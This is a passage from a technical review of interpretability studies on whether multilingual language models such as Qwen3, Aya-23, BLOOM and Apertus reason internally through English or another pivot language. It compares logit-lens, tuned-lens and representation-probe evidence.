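#### Reasoning models and the English pathway

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied three versions of Qwen2.5, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek, another Chinese company, had trained further to imitate its reasoning model R1. The Qwen team pretrained these models, so they are not evidence about the models DeepSeek pretrained itself, even though they have DeepSeek in their names.

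The researchers used 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, along with harder competition problems. They made each model write out its reasoning in the language of the problem, cut the reasoning short at various points and asked for the answer. This let them measure how often a model knew an answer before it had written it down. If $a(r)$ is the proportion of problems solved with a fraction $r$ of the reasoning, and $g(r)$ is the proportion of those solutions in which the answer already appears in the retained text, the score is

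$$\text{LRS} = \int_0^1 a(r)\,\bigl(1 - g(r)\bigr)\,dr$$

For the school problems, the largest model scored 0.53 in English, 0.47 in Japanese, 0.45 in Chinese and 0.30 in Swahili, so Chinese had no special advantage on this measure. The answer tended to appear earlier in the Chinese reasoning, which lowers the score even if the model is good at Chinese. Its average accuracy over all the cuts was 0.70 in Chinese and 0.75 in English, and the two smaller models were slightly more accurate in Chinese.

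Liu and colleagues then used the logit lens to track the rank of the correct answer through the layers. The rank changed in a very similar way in all 11 languages. This is consistent with a shared computation, but the test could not reveal a pivot language because the answers were numbers written with the same digits in every language.

They argue from the similarity between hidden states that the shared pathway is centred on English. At each cut, they calculated the cosine similarity between the last token's hidden state and the corresponding state for the English version of the problem. The similarity was higher for languages with plenty of training text, including Chinese and Russian, than for Japanese or Telugu. In German, it was almost as high for problems the model got wrong as for those it got right, so shared correct answers can't fully explain the similarity.

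The comparison lacks an equivalent test with Chinese at the centre. Liu and colleagues compared each language with English and with the average of the remaining languages (up to nine, including Chinese). If Chinese were a second centre, the average would largely hide it. Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so a high value for Chinese and English can't show which of them is the pivot. The researchers acknowledge that German may be close to English partly because the languages are related. Testing whether Japanese and Korean states lie closer to the Chinese or the English ones would be more revealing.

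#### Swapping layers in Qwen3

In *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) replaced some of Qwen3's layers. They started from the 8-billion-parameter base model and made a separate reasoning model for each of six languages. They translated about 500,000 English examples into the other five languages and trained each model on roughly 10 billion tokens. For comparison, they also trained versions that received questions in each language but reasoned in English.

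The researchers first looked at how training had changed the parameters. In layers 13 to 22 of the model's 36 layers (counting from zero), the changes for different languages had an average cosine similarity of about 0.6, but the similarity was low in the first and last layers. They interpret the middle block as a core that is largely independent of language. However, the models learned from translations of the same examples, so some of the similarity may come from the shared content.

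They then copied those ten middle layers from the English model into each of the others. In French, German, Spanish and Swahili, the combined models still reasoned in the intended language. In Chinese, about 60% of the reasoning traces switched to English partway through. Copying only layers 13 to 20 restored Chinese reasoning completely. The scores below are averages over five sets of tests, and for Chinese they come from the model with only layers 13 to 20 copied.

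| Language of the questions | Reasoning in that language | After the layer swap | Reasoning in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.4 | 74.7 | 75.0 |
| German | 72.6 | 75.2 | 75.7 |
| Spanish | 72.4 | 74.8 | 74.3 |
| Chinese | 70.8 | 71.6 | 73.9 |
| Swahili | 67.0 | 69.1 | 70.5 |

The leak into English may come from the copied layers, which were taken from a model that had just learned to reason in English, so it isn't evidence that the original Qwen3 passes through English. The result is better evidence of where the choice of language takes place. In Chinese, this choice seems to involve layers 21 and 22, slightly earlier than in French, where the output stayed French as long as the copied block ended by layer 22.

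As a control, Lasbordes and colleagues copied the middle layers of the Chinese and German models into the French one. Its average stayed at 72.3 with the Chinese layers and was 72.1 with the German layers. Only the English layers improved it, which gives some support to the idea that English has a special role. One explanation is that Qwen3's middle layers already suit English, so English training builds on them more effectively. But the English model was also the only one trained on original text. The others were trained on machine translations, whose errors could have left them with weaker reasoning layers.

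The Chinese model also did better on English questions, averaging 74.5 compared with 70.8 on Chinese ones. The French, German and Spanish models gained only about 1.4 points when questions were in English. Lasbordes and colleagues attribute the pattern to each language's distance from English inside the base model. Translation quality in the tests may also contribute, although the researchers corrected some faulty items.

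The swap doesn't seem to have brought in English-speaking culture, which matters for Zhong and colleagues' claim that a latent language brings its culture with it. On a test of everyday knowledge, written by native speakers and often about local customs, the Chinese model scored 75.0 before the swap and 74.8 after.

#### A Korean-trained Qwen

Kwon, Jang and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct test in *Isolating the Language Shell* because they use Korean, which is neither English nor Chinese. They trained copies of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 7,215 mathematics problems in Korean. The copies learned from the same solutions, but one received them in English, one in Korean and one in English with Korean names and key terms. They then tested the copies on easy and medium problems.

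| Training solutions | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Korean in the reasoning, easy | Korean in the reasoning, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.8% | 19.2% | 98.0% | 97.4% |
| English | 88.8% | 35.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Korean | 82.8% | 25.6% | 98.6% | 99.2% |
| Mixed | 85.2% | 40.8% | 12.6% | 1.0% |

They applied the logit lens at every generated position and summed the probability of all Korean tokens at each layer. In the copy trained on mixed solutions, Korean tokens had noticeable probability in the late layers on the easy problems, but this almost vanished on the medium ones. Its middle layers showed no clear differences. Its internal states therefore changed mainly near the output, matching the language it was writing.

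This design can't distinguish an English pivot from a Chinese one because it counts everything that isn't Korean together. A simple fix would be to count Chinese characters and Latin letters separately at each layer. Modern Korean text uses few of either, so the counts would give a reasonable first answer about which language Qwen3 pivots through.

Kwon and colleagues also trained copies of Qwen3 on Chinese problems. On the medium problems, the copy trained on English solutions got 44.4% right, compared with 35.2% for the copy trained on Chinese solutions. Qwen3 evidently learned this kind of mathematics better from English than from translated Chinese, even when the questions were in Chinese. But this result concerns the language of written reasoning, and doesn't show that the model passes through English internally when it writes in Chinese.

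### Possible reasons for the difference

Baichuan-2 appears to lean towards Chinese and recent Qwen models towards English, but part of this contrast probably comes from differences in measurement. Wu and colleagues decoded tokens in Baichuan-2, while Liu and colleagues measured how close Qwen's hidden states were to those for English text. The two findings are compatible. Wu and colleagues also tested sentence pairs and found that English and Chinese states were close in Baichuan-2, so it might also look centred on English if its states were compared only with those for English text. Conversely, Qwen might lean towards Chinese if researchers scored its decoded tokens on English Wikipedia.

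The subject matter also differs, since the Baichuan-2 result comes from encyclopedia articles and most of the recent Qwen results come from mathematics. A model could use Chinese for encyclopedia articles and English for mathematics, particularly if it learned mathematics and programming largely from English sources. Code may strengthen a model's reliance on English even when a training report lists it separately. Wu and colleagues found that Llama-2's middle layers often favoured the English word "and" after a comma in a Python list, where the next token should have been another item. Repeating this test on Baichuan-2 would show whether code leads to English in the middle layers of a model that otherwise leans towards Chinese.

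Further training could also have moved the reasoning models towards English. In the Korean experiment, about 7,000 English solutions were enough to reduce the Korean in the model's written reasoning from 98% to less than 1%, although the middle layers seem harder to change than the output. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) suggests that reinforcement learning pushes written reasoning towards a language that the model already favours internally. In that case, post-training would expose an existing English bias rather than create one. Liu and colleagues found similar gaps between languages when they repeated their truncation tests on an ordinary instruction-following Qwen2.5, but those tests don't measure closeness to English, so they can't show when the bias arose.

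The proportions of the training data remain a plausible explanation, but nobody outside the companies can check them. The share of English or code may have grown between Qwen1.5 and Qwen3, or neither may have. Running the same lens test on each generation's base models, with text in a third language such as Korean, would show whether the pivot changed. Alibaba would have to publish the proportions before anyone could link a change to them.

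## Balanced multilingual models

If the training data determines the pivot language, a model with no dominant language should pivot through several languages or none. This is hard to test because few large models are trained on an even mix of languages, and researchers call models "balanced" for different reasons.

### Three meanings of "balanced"

In the strictest sense, a balanced multilingual model is trained on the same amount of text in each of its languages. Harrasse and colleagues trained such a model on five languages, with 20% of the text in each. LLM-jp 2.0 also meets this definition, with two languages. Lucie comes close to an equal split between English and French, but Jais does not come close to one between English and Arabic.

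A weaker condition is that no language makes up a majority of the training data. BLOOM, an open model from the BigScience research project, meets this condition. *BLOOM* (2022) reports a training corpus of 1.61 terabytes in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages, including 485 gigabytes of English. *Investigating the Translation Performance of a Large Multilingual Language Model* (2023) gives the English share as 30%. English was still the largest language, so if the largest language always became the pivot, BLOOM should use English as its pivot too.

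Aya-23's "balanced" label seems to rest mainly on its post-training. Trinley and colleagues describe its pretraining corpus as balanced but unpublished. However, *Aya 23* (Aryabumi, Dang and colleagues, 2024) says only that the base models, from Cohere's Command series, were pretrained on a mixture that includes text in 23 languages. It doesn't give each language's share, and it uses the word "balanced" for the tokeniser's training text. The post-training was clearly multilingual, with 55,000 examples by native speakers, 1.1 million translated examples, 1.63 million synthetic ones and a much larger collection built from templates. Aya-23 may therefore be an English-heavy model with unusually multilingual post-training. The same doubt applies to a later model, Aya Expanse, which Cohere Labs' *Model Card for Aya-Expanse-32B* describes as a Command model with added multilingual preference training.

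A model can evidently treat languages evenly in its answers and still have English in its middle layers, because post-training can change the language of the answers without changing those layers. *LinguaMap* demonstrates this with Qwen-3-32B, which answered in the language of the question only 8% of the time when the instructions were in English and the question was in another language. Training just the last two layers on about 2,000 examples raised the figure to over 99%.

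Google's Gemma-2, at the other end of the scale, is probably better described as English-dominated than as English-only. Schut and colleagues list it as trained on English alone, but it wrote sentences in four other languages for their study, so its training text must have included more than English.

### English words in ordinary sentences

Schut and colleagues tested Aya-23 and Gemma-2 alongside Llama-3.1 and Mixtral. They gave the models sentence openings in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, ten for each of 72 words. The openings allowed different continuations, so "They adopted a" could continue with "animal" or "daughter".

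For each word in the resulting sentences, GPT-4o looked for the closest match among the English words decoded from the model's layers and rated the match from 1 to 5. The researchers checked 100 of these ratings by hand. A word counted as passing through English if its match scored at least 4, the rating for a close synonym. The table shows the percentage of words that met this standard.

| Model | Dutch | French | German | Mandarin | Average |
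|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 72 | 67 | 72 | 71 | 70 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 69 | 63 | 71 | 69 | 68 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 51 | 57 | 58 | 55 | 55 |
| Aya-23-35B | 58 | 49 | 50 | 41 | 50 |

The averages fit the idea that a more multilingual model relies less on English, but the results for individual languages fit it less well. Mixtral officially supports French and German but not Dutch or Mandarin, yet English is about equally common in all four. English also appears for more Dutch words in Aya-23, which supports Dutch, than in Llama-3.1, which does not.

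Spelling may account for some of the Dutch result, because the percentages appear to include words such as "water" that are spelled the same in Dutch and English. The study's word list has 14 such words. The researchers count none for German, even though the list includes "Bank", "Bus" and "Taxi", probably because German nouns are capitalized.

Mandarin avoids this problem, and it also has the widest gap between Gemma-2 and Aya-23. The tokenisers can't explain that gap. Of 64 Mandarin words that Schut and colleagues counted, 50 are single tokens in Gemma-2 and 47 in Aya-23. None are single tokens in Mixtral, but its percentage is close to Gemma-2's. This counts against the suggestion from the Llama-2 study that a model relies less on English when a language has its own tokens.

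Schut and colleagues suggest that model size could also matter, with smaller models passing through English more often. But Aya-23 is only slightly larger than Gemma-2 and half the size of Llama-3.1, so its low figure is probably due more to training than to size. It is unclear whether pretraining or post-training made the difference. Aya-23-35B is a further-trained version of Command R, so running the same test on Command R would show how much the extra training changed the result.

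#### Content words and function words

An average over all words also hides the difference between content words and function words. When Llama-3.1 continued a French sentence about a boat, the nouns for "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English first, but "du" and "le" did not. Llama-3.1 and Aya-23, the two models in which function words rarely appeared in English first, also have the lowest averages, so these words may explain part of the gap between them and Gemma-2 and Mixtral. Comparing only nouns and verbs would be more useful for the question of balance.

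Function words are also harder to match. The French word "du" can correspond to "of the", "from the", "some" or nothing at all in English. The choice between "le" and "la" depends on the gender of the French noun, which English doesn't mark. So a low score for function words doesn't necessarily mean that the model handles them in a separate French space.

The method also searched only for English, a limit that matters more for balanced models. If Aya-23 reached a Dutch word through German, the method would count the word as not passing through English. Half of Aya-23's words had no English equivalent in the decoded layers, and those could have passed through another language or none.

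### Steering and blended facts

Schut and colleagues steered the models, much as Wu and colleagues had steered Llama-3, to test whether the English-like content affects what the models write. They added one vector to push the model towards a topic and another to push it towards the output language. They counted an attempt as successful if the sentence contained the intended word and did not break down into repetition.

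Topic vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even better than those from the language the model was writing in. Schut and colleagues argue that in a truly shared space all languages should have worked equally well. However, topic vectors from different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so most of their content was shared. English vectors might also work better because they are less noisy, since a meaning spread over several tokens is harder to capture in one vector. English words on the list average 1.2 to 1.4 tokens, depending on the model, while Mandarin words average 3.5 in Mixtral. Wu and colleagues, using simpler pairs of words, had found English about as effective as the language of the text.

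The researchers also blended hidden states for the same fact in two languages, such as the capital of Canada in Dutch and English:

$$h_\alpha = \alpha\, h(\text{hoofdstad van Canada}) + (1-\alpha)\, h(\text{capital of Canada})$$

If each state is the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for the language, mixing the two states changes only the language part. The model should then still give the right city for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The results roughly matched this, with accuracy usually falling between the model's accuracies in the two languages.

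All four models, including Aya-23, were most likely to answer in English. This suggests that English has an advantage in Aya-23 that it shouldn't have in an evenly balanced model. The advantage could arise in the last layers, though, which determine the output language. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that models often switch to English when the prompt is in another language. Many capitals, including Ottawa, also have the same name in several of the languages, so fewer answers can reveal a language preference.

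### Aya-23 in translation

Trinley and colleagues compared the 8-billion-parameter Aya-23 with Llama-3.1-8B and Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B on 54 word-translation tasks. They searched the decoded layers for 13 languages: English, German, Dutch, French, Spanish, Italian, Russian, Estonian, Finnish, Hindi, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Aya-23 supports all of these except Estonian and Finnish.

When translating from English into Chinese, the models differed in which languages appeared in their layers. In Llama-3.1, English was strongest until the final layers, where Chinese appeared, and few other languages were visible. In Aya-23, Japanese was only one of several languages that appeared in layers 20 to 27, where English was stronger. In Chinese-LLaMA-2, Chinese was strongest through most of the layers.

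Japanese was also present at a steady level in Chinese-LLaMA-2, so Japanese words in a translation into Chinese are not unique to balanced models. Some of them may not be Japanese, since Trinley and colleagues acknowledge that their Chinese and Japanese word lists probably still overlap.

For a broader comparison, they calculated the area under each language's probability curve across the layers. They report that Aya-23 differed significantly from Llama-3.1 in 8 of the 13 languages, but name only seven: German, Russian, Chinese, Spanish, Japanese, Korean and Italian. If English isn't the eighth, Aya-23 shows more of other languages without showing significantly less English. That would be a weaker balance than several languages replacing English.

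The area also includes the last layers, where the answer appears. Llama-3.1 doesn't officially support Russian, Chinese, Japanese or Korean, so it may score lower in them only because it translates into them less well. Including these layers also distorts the finding that the output language changed the curves of 12 languages and the input language changed those of only 7, because a language almost always has a larger area when the answer is in that language. Measuring only the middle layers, and only languages that are neither the source nor the target, would remove most of this effect.

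#### Neurons and mixed-language text

Trinley and colleagues also examined individual neurons, the units inside each layer's small network. They took French and Chinese sentences and replaced 25%, 50% or 75% of the words with dictionary translations into English, Spanish, Italian, Japanese or Korean. For each mixture, they collected the neurons that accounted for 90% of all activations and left out those common to every mixture. They then measured the overlap between two mixtures by dividing the number of neurons found in both by the number found in at least one.

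Balanced training does not appear to have changed how languages share neurons in Aya-23. Mixtures based on French overlapped more than those based on Chinese in 28 of its 32 layers, which falls between the counts for Llama-3.1 (24) and Chinese-LLaMA-2 (31). The average differences were tiny, between 0.004 and 0.006. Trinley and colleagues attribute the pattern to script and language family rather than training data, which is plausible because three of the five added languages share the Latin alphabet with French.

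A different method gave the opposite result. For each language mixture, the researchers identified the 1,000 neurons in Aya-23 whose activity best indicated that a text was mixed. Pairs of Chinese-based mixtures shared an average of 332 of these neurons, compared with 138 for French-based pairs. Most of the neurons were in layers 27 to 31, whereas earlier work on other models had found language-specific neurons in both the first and last layers. Trinley and colleagues suggest that balanced training may have moved language-specific processing towards the output. They concede, however, that their neurons detect mixing rather than a language. They also applied this method only to Aya-23, so the difference from other models could come from the task.

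### Word-by-word readings of BLOOM and Qwen3

*LinguaMap* tests BLOOM-7.1B, Qwen-3-8B and Qwen-3-32B on multiple-choice questions in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. It uses a program to estimate the language of the words decoded at each layer.

In both Qwen models, English had the highest probability through most of the layers. In the larger model, the language of the question overtook it only after layer 55. Since the program's probabilities for all languages add up to one, a strong lead for English means a low probability for Chinese. This result is therefore better evidence of an English pivot in Qwen3 than tests that group English and Chinese together.

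In BLOOM, by contrast, the language of the question had a probability between 0.4 and 1 up to layer 10 for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese questions, and a slightly lower one for Spanish and French. All five probabilities fell in the middle layers and recovered after layer 20. English stayed below 0.1 throughout, although it was the largest language in the training text, at 30 per cent.

The details are less certain. High values in the early layers may partly reflect the question itself, and Arabic, Hindi and Japanese are easier for a language identifier to recognize because each has its own script. BLOOM also answered only 16% of the questions correctly, below the about 25% expected from guessing among four options. If the model had not computed an answer, its middle layers would not contain one in any language.

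Even so, English questions and their translations seem to have reached a common representation in BLOOM's middle layers, where their average hidden states had cosine similarities of 0.97 to 0.99. These values probably overstate how much meaning the states share, because *LinguaMap* doesn't subtract the similarity between unrelated questions.

### When no language stands out

Flat curves like BLOOM's could have several explanations besides the absence of a pivot in a balanced model. The logit lens may be unable to decode the model's middle layers. Several languages may share the probability on every prompt. Or each prompt may have a clear pivot that disappears in the average because it differs from prompt to prompt.

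These are easy to confuse. Suppose four prompts have answers that a model could express in English, German, Spanish or Japanese, none of which is the source or target language.

| What happens in the middle layers | Scores on each prompt | Total score | Average share of each language |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lens finds almost nothing | 0.01 for every language | 0.04 | 25% |
| The languages share the probability | 0.20 for every language | 0.80 | 25% |
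| Each prompt has a different pivot | 0.80 for one language, 0 for the others | 0.80 | 25% |

The average shares are identical, but the total score separates the unreadable layer from the other two. To distinguish a shared probability from a changing pivot, one has to look at single prompts. If $q_x(\ell)$ is the share of language $\ell$ on prompt $x$ and $\bar{q}$ is the average over all $N$ prompts, then

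$$H(\bar{q}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x H(q_x) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_x D_{\text{KL}}(q_x \,\|\, \bar{q})$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, which measures how evenly the languages share the probability, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far a single prompt's distribution is from the average. In the example, $H(\bar{q})$ is always 2 bits, which come entirely from the first sum when the languages share the probability on every prompt and entirely from the second when each prompt has its own pivot.

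The curves for Aya-23 are averages, so they can't show whether English, Japanese and other languages appear together or on different words. The scores for individual prompts would show which. The threshold of 0.1 could also hide an even mixture. If all 13 languages were equally probable, each would have a probability of at most 0.077, so a threshold on each language's score would remove them all.

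The evidence for BLOOM points more towards unreadable layers, because the tokens Wu and colleagues found there were mostly meaningless symbols. The readings in *LinguaMap* also vary widely around their averages. An even mixture on every prompt would produce little variation, so the spread suggests either that the leading language changes between prompts or that the language identifier labels fragments unreliably. *LinguaMap* interprets the layers as mixing features of several languages.

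Researchers still can't tell from a low total score whether an unreadable layer contains a pivot. They could first use activation patching to test whether the layer contains the meaning. If copying its hidden state into another prompt changes the answer to the copied concept, the layer contains the meaning and the lens failed to decode it. They could then remove from the hidden state whatever distinguishes one language from the rest, and repeat this for each language. If BLOOM translates from French into Chinese through Spanish, removing the Spanish part should damage the translation more than removing the Japanese part. If it has no pivot, removing any third language's part should make little difference.

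## Whether different probes find the same pivot

BLOOM's middle layers may look unreadable because the logit lens works badly on this model. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of BLOOM's layers, the lens often outputs the latest input token instead of a plausible next token. This would also make the early layers appear to use the language of the question, as they did in *LinguaMap*.

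In the Japanese and Chinese models too, a pivot could be a product of the method rather than a property of the model. Bayazit and colleagues tested for this by applying three methods, or probes, to the same hidden states. They used up to 12 models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and up to 27 languages. The models ranged from GPT-2 and Llama-2 to Aya-23 and Apertus, an open Swiss model built for many languages, but included no Japanese or Chinese model.

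### Three readings of the same hidden state

The logit lens, the first probe used, can mislead because later layers may add much the same vector to every hidden state, and the direction that represents a feature can change from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues measured the distortion in GPT-Neo-2.7B, an English model, by comparing each token's average probability under the lens with its average probability in the final output. The two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of two models from another family differed by only 0.0068 bits, although one was 75 times the size of the other.

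The tuned lens corrects for this with a matrix $A_j$ and a vector $b_j$ for each layer $j$:

$$P_{\text{tuned}}(x_{n+1} \mid h^{(j)}) = \operatorname{softmax}\left(U\left(A_j h^{(j)} + b_j\right)\right)$$

Bayazit and colleagues trained their lenses to match the models' final predictions on web text, with equal amounts from each of the 27 languages.

The third method, the representation probe, used a bell-shaped distribution for each language. The researchers fitted the distributions to one set of prompts and tested them on another.

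Each probe gives a probability $q(\ell)$ for every candidate language. Besides the pivot rate and entropy, Bayazit and colleagues compared the probes on two measures:

$$ \text{dominance} = \max_{\ell} q(\ell)$$

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_{\ell} q_x^{a}(\ell) = \arg\max_{\ell} q_x^{b}(\ell)\right]$$

Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many languages, and dominance is high when one language has most of it. Agreement is the fraction of prompts on which probes $a$ and $b$ rank the same language first. The next table uses invented numbers for a French prompt.

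| Probe | English | French | Spanish | Entropy | Dominance | Pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.30 bits | 0.6 | English |
| Representation probe | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.36 bits | 0.5 | None |

The two probes have similar entropy and dominance curves, but only one of them finds a pivot. Similar curves therefore don't show that two probes have found the same language.

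### English in Llama-2, Aya-23 and Apertus

The first experiments applied the logit lens to copying, gap-filling and translation tasks with a known answer in each language. The translation test had 16,146 prompts in nine non-English languages, so any English in the middle layers met the strict definition of a pivot. English competed strongly with the answer language in Llama-2, less in Aya-23 and least in Apertus, where the answer language also rose in earlier layers. Copying gave the clearest signal for the language of the prompt. More languages competed in gap-filling, especially in Llama-2 and Aya-23.

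This order matches how well the models handle many languages, which isn't the same as how balanced their training mix is. Developers haven't fully published the mixes, so Bayazit and colleagues ranked the models by accuracy on INCLUDE, a set of exam questions covering 44 language groups. Llama-2 scored 27.7%, Aya-23 40.1% and Apertus 53.1%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 48.9%, ahead of Aya-23, although Schut and colleagues had found more English in the largest Llama-3.1 they tested than in the larger Aya-23. A model can evidently do well in many languages because it is better overall, without a more even training mix.

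The researchers then compared all three probes on 882 INCLUDE questions in ten languages, again excluding English. For the two lenses, they identified the language of short continuations from the intermediate layers.

The logit lens gave English much more probability than the tuned lens and the representation probe, which favoured the language of the question. The logit lens and the representation probe differed most in models such as Llama-3.1, between half and three quarters of the way through the layers. There, the logit lens still gave English a good deal of probability, while the representation probe already favoured the language of the question. In Apertus, both gave English little probability.

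The scoring method also affected the result. The logit lens showed more English in these open-ended continuations than in the translation test, which counted only the correct English word. In the continuations, any English text counted, even if it was unrelated to the question.

### What the tuned lens can erase

Two of the three probes favour the language of the question, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because both learn from text in that language. Turkish text normally continues in Turkish, so the tuned lens learns to turn the hidden states of Turkish text into Turkish tokens. The representation probe learns from hidden states labelled as Turkish because the text was Turkish. If a model did produce English-like states while reading Turkish, those states would be among the Turkish training examples for both probes. The representation probe would then detect English only if those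 states were hard to distinguish from the ones English text produces.

This is essentially why Wendler and colleagues rejected the tuned lens for Llama-2. Even a simple correction can remove an intermediate language. When Zhong and colleagues added a single average vector to Swallow's hidden states at layer 26, the most probable tokens changed from English to Japanese. A tuned lens can add such a vector through $b_j$ and adapt the shift to each language through $A_j$. Bayazit and colleagues accept that their tuned lens may have partly replaced the intermediate language with the final one.

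Belrose and colleagues checked that the features with the most influence on the tuned lens also tend to influence the model's output. This doesn't address the concern about language, because a feature that selects Turkish for the final answer would pass the check even if the layer's content were closer to English.

The logit lens avoids this problem because it needs no training. It may still favour English tokens in general, which would matter most for the open-ended continuations. But a general preference for English can't easily explain the translation results for Llama-2, because it would raise the probability of unrelated English words as well as the correct one, and the test counted only tokens that could begin the correct word.

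Interventions also provide some support. In *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), the logit lens and activation patching both placed the start of an English-leaning phase at about layer 16 when the source was English and the target was Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian. This shows that decoding and a causal test can agree on where such a phase begins, although English was not strictly a pivot here because it was also the source language.

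### What the position of a hidden state can reflect

The representation probe has its own biases, which are easiest to see in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Shani and Basirat, 2025), whose method Bayazit and colleagues adapted. Shani and Basirat studied two older models, a 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM and the 1.3-billion-parameter mGPT, using 100 parallel sentences in each of nine languages: Arabic, Czech, English, French, Hindi, Icelandic, Indonesian, Portuguese and Spanish.

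They use "dominance" in a different sense, for how strongly one language attracts the hidden states of the others. If $P_j(T \mid S)$ is the average probability that the probe gives language $T$ for tokens from language $S$ at layer $j$, then

$$D_j(T) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{S \neq T} P_j(T \mid S)$$

The scores were near zero in the first and last layers and around 0.1 in the middle ones. English scored 0.10 in BLOOM's middle layers, below French, Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi, although it made up the largest share of the training text. Shani and Basirat conclude that no language dominates and that the languages largely share one space in the middle layers.

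Scores of 0.1 seem small, but they add up to a lot of mixing. At BLOOM's layer 8, the nine scores sum to 0.90. Since each score averages over eight source languages, the average probability that the probe gave to languages other than a token's own was

$$\frac{8}{9} \times 0.90 = 0.80$$

A token's own language therefore received only about 20% of the probability, compared with 11% for an even split among nine languages. The figures support the claim that no single language dominates but also show that the probe could barely separate the languages in that layer.

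Some of the probe's mistakes are hard to interpret as pivots. Across BLOOM's middle layers, it assigned 32% of Spanish tokens to Hindi and only 1% to Portuguese. BLOOM is unlikely to process Spanish through Hindi. Shani and Basirat suggest that punctuation in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, or the way the tokeniser splits Hindi words may be responsible. The probe also assigned 37% of Czech tokens to Icelandic. Neither language was in BLOOM's training data, so the probe may have detected how unfamiliar the text was to BLOOM as well as which language it was in.

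The shape of the distributions could also produce false pivots. Suppose, in one dimension, that the hidden states for language A have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while those for language B have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. A hidden state at 4 is closer to A's mean, but it is four standard deviations from A's mean and two from B's. If both languages have the same prior, the probe gives B more than 99% of the probability. If one language's hidden states are widely scattered, the probe can therefore assign it unusual tokens from all the others.

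This matters for Apertus, which pivoted almost entirely to languages other than English under the representation probe. Bayazit and colleagues group these languages together in their results. If Ukrainian pivoted to Russian and Portuguese to Spanish, the pivots would probably reflect similarity between languages. If most languages pivoted to the same unrelated language, a widely scattered distribution would be a better explanation.

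Words shared between languages are also a complication, because both probing and decoding have difficulty assigning them to one language. Shani and Basirat looked at tokens for which the probe gave another language at least ten times the probability of the correct one. Most were punctuation marks or proper names. Between English and French, the nouns among them were mainly words with a common origin or loanwords such as "club".

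#### Language or script

Hidden states may also group by script. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, wrote the same sentences in their usual script and in Latin letters, then identified the neurons and features most specific to each version. The two sets generally overlapped by less than 30%, and the sets for the romanised versions had almost no overlap with those for English. Shuffling the words within sentences had much less effect, and for languages with distinctive scripts, the overlap between original and shuffled text often exceeded 70%.

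Verma and colleagues selected features that differ between languages, so their result may exaggerate how much script affects a whole hidden state. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) examined whole hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B. In the early layers, a simple classifier could hardly tell ordinary Hindi and Arabic text from romanised versions of the same sentences, but in the later layers it was almost always right. A representation probe that separates Hindi from English in late layers could therefore be relying partly on script.

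Bayazit and colleagues recognize this concern and reply that their results were stable across science, humanities and social science questions. This doesn't rule out an effect of script, because each language had the same script in every subject. In a more relevant check, they added six languages, including Marathi and Urdu, that share a script or a family with languages already in the test, and the curves changed little. A test with romanised sentences would separate script from language more directly.

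Script can mislead decoding probes too. When Gurgurov and colleagues prompted Llama-2-13B to rewrite a Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, its middle and upper layers yielded "ka", "adu" and "va", which spell the Malayalam word "kaduva" in Latin letters. A language-identification program might mistake these fragments for English.

### Changes during training

Bayazit and colleagues also followed OLMo-2-7B and Apertus-8B through pretraining, using parallel sentences in 21 languages. They tested ten versions of each model, from about 210 billion to about 4 trillion training tokens.

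In OLMo-2, the representation probe separated the languages clearly from the first version onwards and found few confident pivots. Decoding showed clear languages only after the first 20% to 30% of the span those versions cover, and it found confident pivots at a moderate rate that rose slowly. The researchers attribute this to English-centred training, which they say leads the hidden states to separate languages early while the route to the output remains biased towards English.

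Both probes show Apertus changing more abruptly, between about 20% and 40% of the span, or roughly 1 to 1.7 trillion tokens. After that, dominance in the late layers reached about 0.9. The tested versions were about 420 billion tokens apart, so the change spanned two or three of them. The study doesn't identify a cause for the change. Apertus continued training after the last tested version.

Agreement between the two probes stayed low throughout training in both models, especially in Apertus. Since dominance was high, this suggests that the probes often assigned high probabilities to different languages for the same prompt. A high probability from one probe is therefore poor evidence that it has identified the right language. The probes' average English scores for Apertus match closely even though the probes disagree about individual prompts.

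Instruction tuning made much less difference. Bayazit and colleagues had expected it to increase English, since its examples are often less multilingual than pretraining text, but they found no systematic shift. This fits an earlier result from Belrose and colleagues, who trained a tuned lens on LLaMA-13B and tested it on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from it. The lens worked almost as well as one trained on Vicuna itself, which suggests that fine-tuning had left the intermediate layers largely unchanged.

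If the same is true of Aya-23, its weaker English probably comes from pretraining, unless its unusually multilingual post-training had an effect that ordinary instruction tuning lacks.

### Comparisons that hold under more than one probe

The table compares the two kinds of evidence for the four models that Bayazit and colleagues discuss in most detail. It omits the tuned lens, which lowers the probability of English in general and so shows little about differences between models.

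| Model | Decoding with the logit lens | Position among hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | English competes strongly | Pivots to English and other languages |
| Aya-23-8B | English is weaker than in Llama-2 | Pivots to English rise sharply, then decline |
| Apertus-8B | English is weakest, and the answer language rises earlier | Almost all pivots are to languages other than English |
| OLMo-2-7B | A moderate rate of confident pivots | Languages stay separate through nearly all layers |

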